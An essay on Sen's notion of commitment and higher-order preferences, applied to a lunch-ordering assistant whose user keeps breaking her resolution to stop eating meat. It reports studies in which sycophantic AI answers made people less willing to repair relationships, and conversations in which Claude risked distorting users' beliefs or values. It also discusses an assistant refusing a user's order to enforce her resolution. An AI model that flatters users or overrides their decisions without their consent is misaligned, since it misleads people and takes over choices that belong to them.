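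He didn't think commitment mattered everywhere. In ordinary shopping it may show up only in unusual acts, such as boycotting South African avocados, and Maya's lunch would be another. He expected it to matter more at work, where no employer can supervise everything, and in decisions about public goods such as parks. If a council charges people for a park according to how much they say they would benefit, they can save money by understating the benefit. Economists had designed elaborate schemes to prevent this, assuming that people give whatever answer pays best.

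Sen mocked that assumption by imagining a stranger who asks a local man the way to the railway station. The man points him to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope and see if it contains anything valuable.

### Ranking Maya's rankings

Sen proposed to describe people with rankings of rankings. Call the set of available lunches X, and the set of possible orderings of those lunches Y. An ordinary preference ordering ranks the members of X. A higher-order ranking, which he called a meta-ranking, ranks the members of Y. Three of the members of Y for Maya's lunches are:

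| Ordering | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taste | Wrap | Salad | Curry |
| Taste with sympathy | Salad | Curry | Wrap |
| Principle | Curry | Salad | Wrap |

Each of these orderings puts a different lunch first on the full menu. Maya thinks the principled ordering is best, taste with sympathy is second, and taste alone is worst. This higher-order ranking shows more than her first choice. If she can't bring herself to follow her principle, she thinks it better to be moved by sympathy than by taste alone. Sen wanted to record such judgments because people often compromise between morality and their other aims.

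Three lunches can be ordered in six ways without ties, so Maya has three more orderings to rank. Suppose she judges them by the principled ordering, which puts curry over salad, salad over wrap, and curry over wrap. One ordering is better than another if it agrees with the principled ordering on every comparison where the other does, and on at least one more.

The ordering curry, wrap, salad puts the right lunch first but ranks factory-farmed chicken above free-range. Taste with sympathy ranks the two kinds of chicken correctly but puts the salad above the curry. By Maya's rule neither ordering is better, and she may have no opinion about which fault is worse. The six orderings make 15 pairs, and her rule ranks 11 of them and leaves four unranked.

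Sen expected that higher-order rankings would often be partial like this. A complete one would have to rank every possible ordering of the options, and even ten lunches have more than 3.6 million orderings, too many for anyone to have opinions about them all.

The higher-order ranking doesn't determine which ordering Maya acts on. She can rank principle first and still choose the wrap most days. If a person's actual choices are regular enough to form an ordering, Sen included that ordering in the ranking too. In his example, the most moral ordering comes first, followed by the one the person acts on, then the one based on her welfare including sympathy, and then the one based on her interests without sympathy. Maya's actual choices might rank much lower. An observer who watched her choose lunch would learn at most which ordering she acts on. Sen thought economists would need introspection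 and conversation to learn the rest.

He also found a nonmoral use for higher-order rankings, which is to measure the gaps between options in a person's welfare ordering. Maya's welfare ordering is salad, curry, wrap. An interviewer could show her two altered versions, one that swaps the salad and the curry and another that swaps the curry and the wrap, and ask which is closer to her real ordering. If Maya picks the first, the gap between salad and curry is presumably the smaller one. (In the invented scores above, it is 1, and the gap between curry and wrap is 2.) If her answers are consistent in certain ways, the interviewer can compare all the gaps without offering her a gamble, and can then estimate them as precisely as he likes by asking about rankings of still higher order.

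### Harsanyi, Frankfurt and Jeffrey on levels of preference

In a 1955 article on welfare and ethics, the economist John Harsanyi had already given a person two preference orderings, one subjective and one ethical. Her subjective preferences are what she actually prefers, whether because of her own interests or for any other reason. Her ethical preferences are what she would prefer on impersonal grounds alone. To find them, she asks which society she would choose if she had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position.

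Sen thought this was an improvement, but that it gave commitment no clear place. A baker might refuse to cross his union's picket line even though he loses pay and doubts that the strike will do the town any good. His loyalty to his workmates is neither impersonal nor self-interested. Under Harsanyi's "anything else", this loyalty seems to belong among the baker's subjective preferences, but then those preferences no longer measure how well off he is. With only two orderings, we also can't express that a third falls between them in moral merit, as taste with sympathy does for Maya.

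*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) reports another complaint, that Harsanyi gives no basis for choosing between the ethical and subjective orderings when they conflict. This is fair, but a ranking of rankings doesn't provide one either. The baker can use it to see which ordering is morally better, but he still has to decide whether to act on it. Sen accepted that he was offering a structure and not a theory, and that people could build different theories with it.

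The philosopher Harry Frankfurt worked with single desires instead of whole orderings. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he defined a second-order desire as a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. A second-order volition is a second-order desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor has a second-order desire to crave the drug, but no matching volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take it.

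Calling one ordering "better" than another is ambiguous in a similar way. Maya might think it would be better to *have* the principled ordering as her tastes, so that curry was her favourite lunch. Sen's example of such a wish is "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more." Or Maya might think it better to *act on* the principled ordering, whatever her tastes, in which case she could be happy to go on loving chicken.

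A volition is closer to a commitment than a mere wish for different tastes is, but it isn't a commitment. Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug, but takes the drug anyway. An addict can have this volition without having resolved or promised anything.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher and decision theorist, needed no new machinery for the higher level. In his decision theory, people's preferences are between propositions, such as "I have curry for lunch" and "I have chicken for lunch". "I prefer curry to chicken" is also a proposition, so it can be an object of preference too, as he discussed in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). With P again meaning "is preferred to", Maya's higher-order preference is:

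(curry P chicken) P (chicken P curry)

She can hold this while also preferring chicken to curry, without contradicting herself. One preference is about lunch and the other is about her.

On this approach, a higher-order preference can rest on any reason. For example, a cook who has just started work at a vegetarian restaurant might want to prefer curry simply because he will be tasting it all day. That reason wouldn't count in Sen's moral ranking of preference orderings. But Sen also allowed rankings by other standards, such as a political ideology or the interests of a class, and these rankings needn't reflect the wishes of the person whose orderings they rank.

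### Wishing to like opera, and helping a neighbour move

*Amartya Sen's commitments* presents the ranking of rankings as Sen's attempt to formalise commitment. Maya has both a commitment and a ranking of rankings, since she has resolved to stop eating meat and thinks the ordering that doesn't put meat first is the better one. But people can have either without the other.

A person can have a higher-order ranking without a commitment. Daniel, for example, prefers films to opera, but he would rather be someone who prefers opera. His wife loves it, and he suspects that he is missing something. He has made no promise or resolution about it, so he breaks no commitment when he goes to the cinema.

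Ruth has promised to help her neighbour move house on Saturday. The day turns out sunny and she would much rather go walking, but she turns up and carries boxes. She acts on a commitment without wishing that she liked carrying boxes more or walking less.

Ruth could have acted as she did without having a higher-order ranking. She may never have compared two orderings, and her only thought may have been that she had promised. One could object that she acted on an ordering that puts keeping promises above walking, so she must rank that ordering above the one that puts walking first. One can always write down such a ranking afterwards, but the objector infers it from what Ruth did and then uses it to explain what she did. The definition that makes everybody a maximiser of her own utility has much the same problem.

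Unlike rankings, promises are also owed to someone who can release you from them. If Ruth's neighbour rings on Friday to say that he has hired removal men, her commitment ends, although her tastes, and what she thinks of them, haven't changed. Daniel's wish that he liked opera isn't owed to anyone, so nobody can release him from it.

### Reasons that people share

Writing about Sen's work in 2001, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explained commitment without using higher-order rankings. According to Peter and Schmid, she links the rationality of committed action to the structure of collective intentions and actions. Roughly, people act from commitment when they see themselves as members of a group and act on reasons the members share.

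The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two flatmates can each clean the kitchen or leave it. The numbers show how good each result is for them, with the first flatmate's number first:

| | Second cleans | Second leaves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First cleans | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First leaves it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each flatmate asks "What should I do?", the answer is not to clean. That gives her 4 instead of 3 if the other cleans, and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. So neither cleans and they get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. If they ask "What should we do?", the answer is that both should clean. Anderson argued that which question it is rational to ask depends on how the flatmates see themselves. If they see themselves as a household, each has a reason to do her part, even if she dislikes cleaning as much as before.

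Sen applied higher-order rankings to the same problem. Suppose both flatmates agree that it would be morally better to prefer cleaning whenever the other person cleans. They might not have this preference, but they could act as if they did. If both do, and each trusts the other to, they get 3 each instead of 1, which is better even by their actual selfish preferences. Unlike in Anderson's solution, each flatmate still decides as an individual, but uses the morally better ranking to do so.

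Sen later went further and claimed that committed people may choose in ways that don't reflect their own goals. According to Peter and Schmid, the philosopher Philip Pettit objected strongly to this. Schmid thinks the claim makes perfect sense if the goals are collective. For example, when a flatmate scrubs the oven, a clean kitchen can be the household's goal without being her private goal.

Anderson's account works well for kitchens and picket lines, and reasonably well for Ruth's promise. It seems less natural for Maya, who eats her lunch alone. She might think of herself as one of the people who don't eat meat, but she could keep to her principle if she had never met another vegetarian, and the chickens she won't eat don't share her reasons. Richard Dudgeon, the Bernard Shaw character Sen offers as a case of commitment, is also hard to fit into the account. He is ready to hang in another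 man's place, but insists that he isn't doing it for the man or the man's wife. He can say only that when the time came to put someone else's neck in the noose, he couldn't do it.

### Who decides what counts as an idealised preference?

The rational, well-informed preferences that Gabriel considered are an example of what researchers in several fields call idealised preferences. These researchers often also require that the person be under no pressure and have plenty of time to think.

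Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, reply that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences, their term for preferences about one's own preferences. Someone who says that only calm reflection reveals what a person really wants has already ranked calm preferences above excited ones. Other people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are more emotional. A man might decide to propose while dancing at a wedding, and think that if he had spent a week weighing the pros and cons, he would have decided against what he really wanted. According to Franklin and colleagues, nobody can define what acting in his best interests means without considering his meta-preferences.

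A theorist could require full information because it makes people's judgements more accurate, without claiming that people want to be fully informed. Full information would then be the theorist's standard, not the person's meta-preference. But someone still has to decide which conditions reveal a person's real preferences. If the person doesn't decide, the theorist does, and in doing so judges which preferences are worth having. Either way, the idealised preferences depend on more than first-order preferences and facts.

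If we ask the person, he may answer differently on Monday morning than he did at the wedding, and we would then have to decide which answer counts. He might want his preferences to be consistent with one another, and Franklin and colleagues describe a similar desire for consistency in ethics as a third-order preference. They don't show that appealing to a higher-order preference always resolves the conflict.

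Franklin and colleagues also distinguish meta-preferences from preferences about how one's preferences change. Maya would like to enjoy curry more. She might be glad if this happened because she learned to cook it properly, but furious if her lunch assistant had caused it with subliminal advertisements. In both cases she would end up with the same taste, which she wanted to have. They think that a system that changes people's preferences must respect both kinds.

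They add, however, that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one. Daniel, for example, strongly dislikes opera and only mildly wishes he liked it. A ticket-booking assistant that sent him to the opera every month would serve his higher-order preference, but he would have a miserable evening each time.

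## When a choice conflicts with a commitment, which should prevail?

Maya's case is harder than Daniel's because she has made a resolution and keeps breaking it. An assistant can either follow her orders and help her break it, or follow her resolution and override what she keeps choosing. It would help to know whether people who notice such a conflict tend to regard the choice or the resolution as the mistake.

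### Breaking a rule you have chosen

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first offered each participant a set of rules for choosing between lotteries. Six of the rules were standard axioms of decision theory, including transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that if you pick one option out of three, you should still pick it when one of the others is removed. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine a later choice or to make that choice themselves, and the decision could affect how much money they earned. To catch people who would agree to anything, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in six reversed rules, such as one that gives you C instead of A if you prefer A to B and B to C. On average, about 85% of participants accepted each axiom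 and about 10% accepted each reversed rule.

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of them taken from earlier studies in which people had broken the axioms. For example, someone might choose a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 when a 20% chance of $7 is also on offer, then switch to the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 lottery is removed. Participants who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Wanting to follow an axiom apparently didn't make participants more likely to follow it.

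In the last stage, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each rule they had accepted alongside their choices that broke it. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| What participants did | Axioms (468 violations) | Reversed rules (124 violations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept their choices | 13% | 35% |
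| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms are often mistakes by the participants' own standards. When their choices conflicted with an axiom, participants sided with the axiom more than three times as often as they gave it up. If the same were true of people's other rules, it would be a good reason to let commitments prevail.

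However, the result depends on the axiom. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data with methods that account for each person making many choices. They found that participants were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its reverse, but only for two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Their own online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, but with a smaller effect. They suggest that people may not recognise that they have broken the more complicated axioms, even when told.

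Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people on one of the complicated axioms. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of violations, and changed them to fit its reverse equally often. Some of them may have been deferring to any rule they had accepted. Participants who scored below average on a cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers, sided with the axiom about twice as often as they dropped it. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. So it isn't clear that people side with their rules more when they reflect more.

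The way researchers present the conflict matters too. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought the reversed rules might have made the real axioms look better by comparison, so they left them out. They also let participants revisit all the relevant choices, including those that didn't conflict with a rule, and chose lotteries that people might have a reason to rank in the "wrong" order. This is one pair:

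| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first leaves you with nothing 38% of the time and the second 42% of the time. The dominance axiom therefore requires you to take the first. But if you do and the last column comes up, you win nothing and know you could have had €30. Someone who wants to avoid that regret might take the second lottery.

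Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the participant later corrected the choice and endorsed the axiom, and intentional if the participant kept the choice and ended up rejecting the axiom. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except dominance.

These experiments show that people can sincerely endorse a rule, break it, and then disagree about whether to correct the choice or the rule. Some people realise that they chose badly, and others realise that the rule was too simple. The experiments are weaker evidence about moral commitments such as Maya's, because the participants had accepted their rules less than an hour earlier, the rules were about consistency in small gambles, and nobody had to live with having broken one.

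### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies commonly rank posts by engagement. They predict which posts each user will click on, reply to or linger over, and show those first. This treats engagement as a revealed preference. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked feed, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

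Overall, users rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher than tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The ranked feed's political tweets were also considerably angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so at least for politics, people's use of the site was a poor guide to what they said they wanted.

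This is a fairly small gap in one area, and it is between two kinds of first-order preference, because someone who says she wants to see more tweets like this one hasn't made a resolution about how to use Twitter. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that each user rated highest. It was less angry than the ranked feed, but it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed roughly the same. If a user had resolved to listen to the other side, a feed based on her ratings of individual tweets would have made this harder.

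Ratings can also mislead, because people like to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people's responses to flattering and less flattering AI answers about conflicts with other people. Those who got flattering answers rated the quality of the response 0.38 points higher, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. They were also 1.08 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.53 points less willing to repair the relationship. Flattering answers strengthened this conviction more among people with a more favourable attitude to AI.

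So a developer who trained a system on these ratings would reward answers that made people less willing to make up after a quarrel. But this doesn't show that the participants went against a commitment. Some of them may have been right, and a friend might also have told them not to apologise. To show that they did go against one, we would need to know what they thought before the conversation about how to treat people they had fallen out with, or what they thought of their decision a month later.

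Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such conflicts in ordinary use of Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and find those that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They used "values" to mean guiding principles that apply across many situations, not passing preferences. Values in this sense are closer to commitments than ratings of tweets are.

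Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate and severe cases of all kinds were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, occurring in about 8% of them. In some of these conversations, users asked Claude to write one romantic message after another and apparently sent them word for word.

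These figures measure the potential for harm, because a conversation rarely shows what a person's values are. For example, a man who asks for help with a love letter might be handing over something he thinks he should do himself, or he might just need help with spelling. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for actual harm, and found signs that people had acted against their own values in about 270 conversations (0.018%). Some of these people had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear cases of people adopting value judgements that weren't their own, but such people might well not notice, or might never come back to complain.

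In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for harm. This is consistent with people rewarding an assistant for taking over decisions they would rather have made themselves. But the users who regretted their messages were not necessarily the ones who gave the thumbs-up, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer. The classification is also fairly rough. Claude's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

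The findings on flattery and on Claude are a problem for methods that treat ratings as preferences plus random noise, as the Boltzmann model does. Random errors average out if engineers collect enough ratings. But if people consistently prefer flattery at the moment of rating, more ratings only strengthen the apparent evidence that flattery is better. Sharma and colleagues found that even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering of two responses higher.

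### Why should a desire about a desire win?

It doesn't follow that commitments should prevail. Someone could accept that Maya's orders conflict with her resolution and still ask why the resolution should have more authority than the orders.

Frankfurt answers that some desires are more fully a person's own because she identifies with them. When the unwilling addict takes the drug, he is in a sense the victim of his craving, because he wanted to act on his desire to abstain instead. If Maya similarly wants to act on her principle rather than her appetite for chicken, then the principle is more her own.

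The philosopher Gary Watson objected to this in *Free Agency* (1975). A desire about a desire is still a desire, so adding one to the conflict only adds one more competing desire. Maya wants the wrap, and she also wants not to act on that want. She might have a third desire, to stop being so strict with herself. If the third outranks the second because it is a level higher, then a fourth could outrank the third, and we would never reach a desire that settles the conflict.

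Frankfurt had anticipated the regress and said that someone can end it by identifying decisively with one of her desires. Watson found this arbitrary. If decisively backing a desire settles the matter, Maya could do that with her desire for the wrap, and the levels of desire would play no part. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared the person to someone checking a sum, who stops after a few checks because she is satisfied that the answer is right, which isn't arbitrary. But this comparison seems to help Watson. The person checking the sum is entitled to stop because she has good grounds for thinking the answer is correct, and a thousand checks by a faulty method would give her no such grounds. If the comparison holds, the decision to back a desire gets its authority from whatever supports it.

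That was roughly Watson's own proposal. He distinguished between what people value and what they merely want. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face but see nothing good about doing it. He can judge this from his view of what is worth doing, without needing a second desire about the first. On this account, Maya's principle has authority over her appetite because it expresses her judgement about what to eat, whether or not she has any opinion about her appetites.

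Maya isn't much like the squash player, because she does see something good about the wrap, its taste. Watson can reply that what counts is her overall judgement, which favours the curry. But he later admitted, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that people sometimes wholeheartedly do something they don't think is best, perhaps because it's fun, without any sense that an alien desire has taken over. If Maya ate her wrap like that, she would be going against her judgement, but it would be odd to say that the person enjoying it wasn't really Maya.

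A more serious difficulty is that a person can be wrong about what she has reason to do, and can act more wisely than she judges. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When he gets the chance, he can't do it, and he thinks this shows that he is weak. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck is responding to good moral reasons that he doesn't recognise as reasons. Getting to know Jim as a person affects what Huck does, even though it hasn't changed what he thinks he should do.

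The same could happen to someone who uses an assistant. Suppose a father finds out that his son is gay and resolves never to speak to him again. He tells his phone's assistant, but every few weeks he rings his son anyway and is then ashamed of having given in. His resolution meets Frankfurt's criterion, since he wants it to prevail, and Watson's, since he judges it best. But he has much better reason to ring his son than to keep to his resolution.

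If authority comes from the reasons people think they have, the father's resolution should prevail over his calls. If it comes from the reasons they actually have, his calls should prevail. The second view seems closer to the truth about what he should do, but it requires somebody to judge that his resolution is a bad one. Designers hoped to avoid such judgements about the content of people's commitments when they treated preferences as value-free.

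It also leaves open who should make that judgement. A friend may be right that the father should ring his son, but that doesn't entitle the friend to dial the number for him. As Putnam argued about Theresa, people can care about making a decision themselves as well as about the outcome. So before an assistant overrides someone, it needs both good reasons and the standing to decide, which the person could give it in advance.

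Promises are different from resolutions. Maya can release herself from her resolution by changing her mind, but Ruth's promise to her neighbour binds her even if she doesn't identify with it or no longer thinks the move is important.

### Is there a consistent Maya underneath?

Economists who accept that people make mistakes often try to correct for them by treating a person's true preference as an idealised one, free of inattention, ignorance, bad reasoning and weak self-control. Critics call this preference purification. An assistant could use it to override Maya's orders and serve the preference she would show if she stopped making errors, without appealing to levels of desire or to moral reasons.

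Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this depends on a strange picture of the mind, in which each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that interferes with what the agent tries to do. Economists would have to remove the effects of the shell to find out what the agent wants. Collins, reviewing Sugden's later book on the subject in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, describes the same picture as a rational being wrapped in a layer of irrationality.

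An example from the literature on nudges illustrates Sugden's argument. A man in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even if he were perfectly attentive, well informed and self-controlled, he could still want whichever he sees first, without making any error of fact or logic. An economist who says that the food's position is distorting his choice, and that he must really prefer one or the other, might therefore be wrong. Removing his errors doesn't necessarily leave a preference that is independent of position, and psychologists haven't found a mental process that produces one.

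Some defenders of purification answer that their view doesn't require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* separates procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which is roughly whether their attitudes fit together. A purified preference can be the one a person would have if her attitudes were coherent. This is a standard for judging her preferences from outside, so it makes no claim about hidden mental processes. Infante and colleagues also concede, in *‘On the Econ within’*, that Daniel Hausman, a critic of their argument, doesn't fully endorse the approach they attacked.

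The structural version avoids the inner agent, but an assistant can't determine from it what Maya wants. She could make her attitudes coherent by ordering the curry or by giving up her resolution. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had the same two ways of resolving each conflict, and in more than a third of cases they used neither. Some may just have been tired. But if a person hasn't settled such a conflict, there may be no fact about how she would settle it.

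Sugden's objection has less force against commitments. Maya made her resolution and can say what it is, so nobody has to reconstruct it by imagining her without her faults. An assistant that takes it into account is relying on something she did. The objection would apply only if the assistant treated the resolution as what the real Maya wants and her appetite as interference. Her liking for chicken is just as much a part of her, which is why keeping the resolution involves a sacrifice.

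Sugden proposes giving people more opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent, instead of trying to satisfy purified preferences. This works well for the man in the cafeteria, who can have cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday. Its implications are less clear for someone who wants help keeping a resolution. If Maya asks in the morning for a menu without meat, granting her request takes away the opportunity to order meat, which she may want at lunchtime. Somebody who only wants to expand her opportunities has to decide whether what she wants in the morning matters more than what she wants at lunchtime.

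### Lapse or change of mind?

Suppose Maya orders a chicken wrap on day 31, after the 30 lunches in the assistant's record. She might have lapsed, breaking a resolution she still holds, or she might have changed her mind and given it up. The order looks the same in both cases, but the assistant should respond differently to each. If she has changed her mind, holding her to the resolution means enforcing a view she no longer has.

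Asking Maya whether she still thinks she should avoid meat can be a misleading test. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton argues that resolutions are meant to withstand desires you expect to have later, and that temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires. At nine in the morning, Maya thinks she shouldn't eat chicken. At half past twelve, when she can smell the grill, she sincerely thinks one wrap won't make any difference. If she orders it, she isn't acting against her judgement at that moment. Holton thinks she may still be weak-willed, because weakness of will consists in giving up a resolution too easily.

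But an assistant can't ignore everything Maya says when she is hungry, or she would never be able to change her mind over lunch. It could check whether she has a new reason. If she has just found out she is anaemic and her doctor has told her to eat meat, she has probably reconsidered her resolution. The smell of the grill isn't a new reason, since she knew chicken smells good when she made the resolution. The assistant could also check whether her new view lasts. If she says the same thing after lunch and again the next morning, she has probably changed her mind. If she groans and says she'll start again tomorrow, she still holds her resolution.

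Neither test is conclusive. People sometimes change their minds without being able to say why, and some feel guilty about breaking a rule long after they have stopped believing in it. Someone who grew up in a strict religious family might feel bad about working on the Sabbath for years after losing her faith. Maya's order might also be neither a lapse nor a change of mind, because she may have decided from the start to eat whatever her grandmother cooks.

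The 24 meat orders don't settle the question either. Many smokers sincerely try to quit many times and fail. But if Maya ordered meat every day for a year, never regretted it and never tried to stop, her resolution would become hard to distinguish from Daniel's wish to like opera.

### Reminding Maya or refusing her order

An assistant could remind Maya that she said she had stopped eating meat and ask whether she wants the wrap anyway, or it could refuse to order it. After a reminder, she can still choose whichever lunch she likes, with her resolution in mind, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did in the last stage of their experiment. If the assistant refuses, she doesn't get the lunch she asked for, even if she has changed her mind about eating meat.

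People would probably call the refusal paternalistic. Philosophers usually define paternalism as interfering with someone's choice for her own good and without her consent. An assistant that refused to buy cigarettes for a smoker who had resolved to quit would fit this definition. Maya's case fits it less well. She gave up meat for the sake of the animals, so an assistant that refused her order for that reason would be enforcing a moral rule. The refusal would be no more acceptable to her, because in both cases the assistant takes over a decision that belongs to the person. Sharma and colleagues similarly warn that an AI system can disempower people by replacing their value judgements with its own, even if the aim is to help them.

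Reminders have drawbacks too. Maya may find them irritating, and one that mentions the suffering of chickens also pressures her. Reminders may also become less effective with repetition. In one version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of using a rule, so they accepted more rules and had more conflicts to review. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise their choices for a given axiom and 65% at the last. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the increase partly to fatigue. If the assistant reminds Maya at every lunch, she may be dismissing the message without reading it by the third week.

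Refusing is easier to defend if Maya asked for it. She might tell the assistant in January not to order her any meat, whatever she says later. Odysseus did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released. The assistant has Maya's consent from January, but at lunchtime she is trying to withdraw it. Odysseus had a good reason to make his instruction irrevocable for a few hours, because the crew would otherwise have steered onto the rocks. Maya has less reason to make hers irrevocable, because she only risks eating a chicken wrap.

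A delay seems better than an irrevocable rule. Maya could cancel the rule whenever she liked, but the cancellation would take effect the next morning. She would miss one wrap if she had really changed her mind, and she could restore the rule after lunch if the smell of the grill had only tempted her. The delay would be too long for someone whose doctor had told her to change her diet immediately, so she would need a way to bypass it, which she might also be tempted to use at lunchtime.

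The table below shows what each view would have the assistant do on day 31. Frankfurt and Watson wrote about free will, not software, so their rows extend what they said.

| View | If Maya lets the assistant choose | If Maya orders the chicken wrap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow revealed preference | Orders meat, as she usually does | Orders the wrap |
| Follow the desire she identifies with (Frankfurt) | Orders the curry, if she wants her principle to win | Asks which desire she wants to win |
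| Follow her judgement of what is best (Watson) | Orders the curry, if she still thinks it best | Asks whether she still thinks the curry best |
| Follow the reasons she actually has | Orders the curry, if her principle is right | Argues for the curry if her principle is right, but refuses the order only if it has the standing to decide |
| Purify her preferences | Orders what she would choose without errors, if that has an answer | Changes the order only if it can identify an error |
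| Give her opportunities (Sugden) | Shows her the whole menu | Orders the wrap |

The case for the commitment is strongest when Maya leaves the choice to the assistant. She has said what she wants to eat and why, and she hasn't said anything that day to contradict it, so ordering the curry doesn't override her. It would be strange for the assistant to break her resolution just because she usually does. If she asks for the wrap, the assistant should probably remind her of the resolution and then order the wrap, unless she has asked it to be stricter.

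Even the reminder should probably be something she has asked for. The father would get one each time he picked up the phone to call his son, and on some evenings it might stop him from calling.

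## Can a commitment be written into a utility or reward function?

To keep Maya's resolution, or even remind her of it, an assistant has to store it somehow. The most convenient place would be the function it already maximises. Philosophers disagree about whether a commitment belongs there, and engineers who try to put one there run into problems with the numbers.

### Does a committed person put her goals aside?

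In *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), Philip Pettit distinguished two things Sen might have meant by commitment. In goal-modifying commitment, a person changes her goals because of other people. For example, Maya used to care only about how lunch tasted, and now she also wants no animal to suffer for it. Utility theory can represent this because it allows people to have any goals. In goal-displacing commitment, she sets her own goals aside and acts on something else. Pettit found this hard to make sense of. Acting on purpose means pursuing a goal in light of your beliefs, so if Maya acts on somebody else's goal, she seems to have made it her own.

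In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen describes a plane passenger enjoying the sun in a window seat. Her neighbour asks her to lower the blind so he can see his screen better to play a computer game. She thinks the game is a waste of his time, but she lowers the blind. She hasn't adopted his goal, since she would rather he did something else. Pettit could reply that she must have had some goal in lowering the blind, perhaps to be considerate.

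Sen answers in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005) that people can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include unselfish ones. The passenger follows a rule about letting other people get on with their lives, which seems different from having a goal. If her goal were to lower blinds for people who wanted them lowered, she would have a reason to walk down the aisle looking for more such people. Her rule only requires her not to refuse when someone asks.

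Pettit could also call "not refusing polite requests" a goal. But if anything that explains an action counts as a goal, then people always pursue their goals by definition. Sen had already complained about a similar definition of utility.

Treating preferences as total evaluations, as Daniel Hausman does, is one way to avoid the dispute. In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), he agreed with Sen that commitment matters and that economists had neglected it, but he counted commitments among the sources of a person's preferences. The passenger would enjoy the sun more with the blind up, but all things considered, she prefers to lower it. On this view, what she prefers differs from what she is committed to only when she is weak-willed or makes a mistake.

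An engineer could therefore keep using one utility function, as long as it reflects the total evaluation. However, a utility function assigns numbers to options, so someone has to decide what the options are, and Sen had found a case in which the obvious answer fails.

### The last apple

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes an example from Sen's 1993 presidential address to the Econometric Society. A dinner guest would like the last apple in a fruit basket, but she takes nothing because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

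Her choices violate contraction consistency, the condition that Nielsen and Rehbeck offered their participants as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. An option that someone chooses from a menu should still be her choice when other options disappear. In symbols, let C(T) be what she chooses from a menu T, and let S be a smaller menu made up of options from T:

if y is in C(T) and y is also in S, then y is in C(S).

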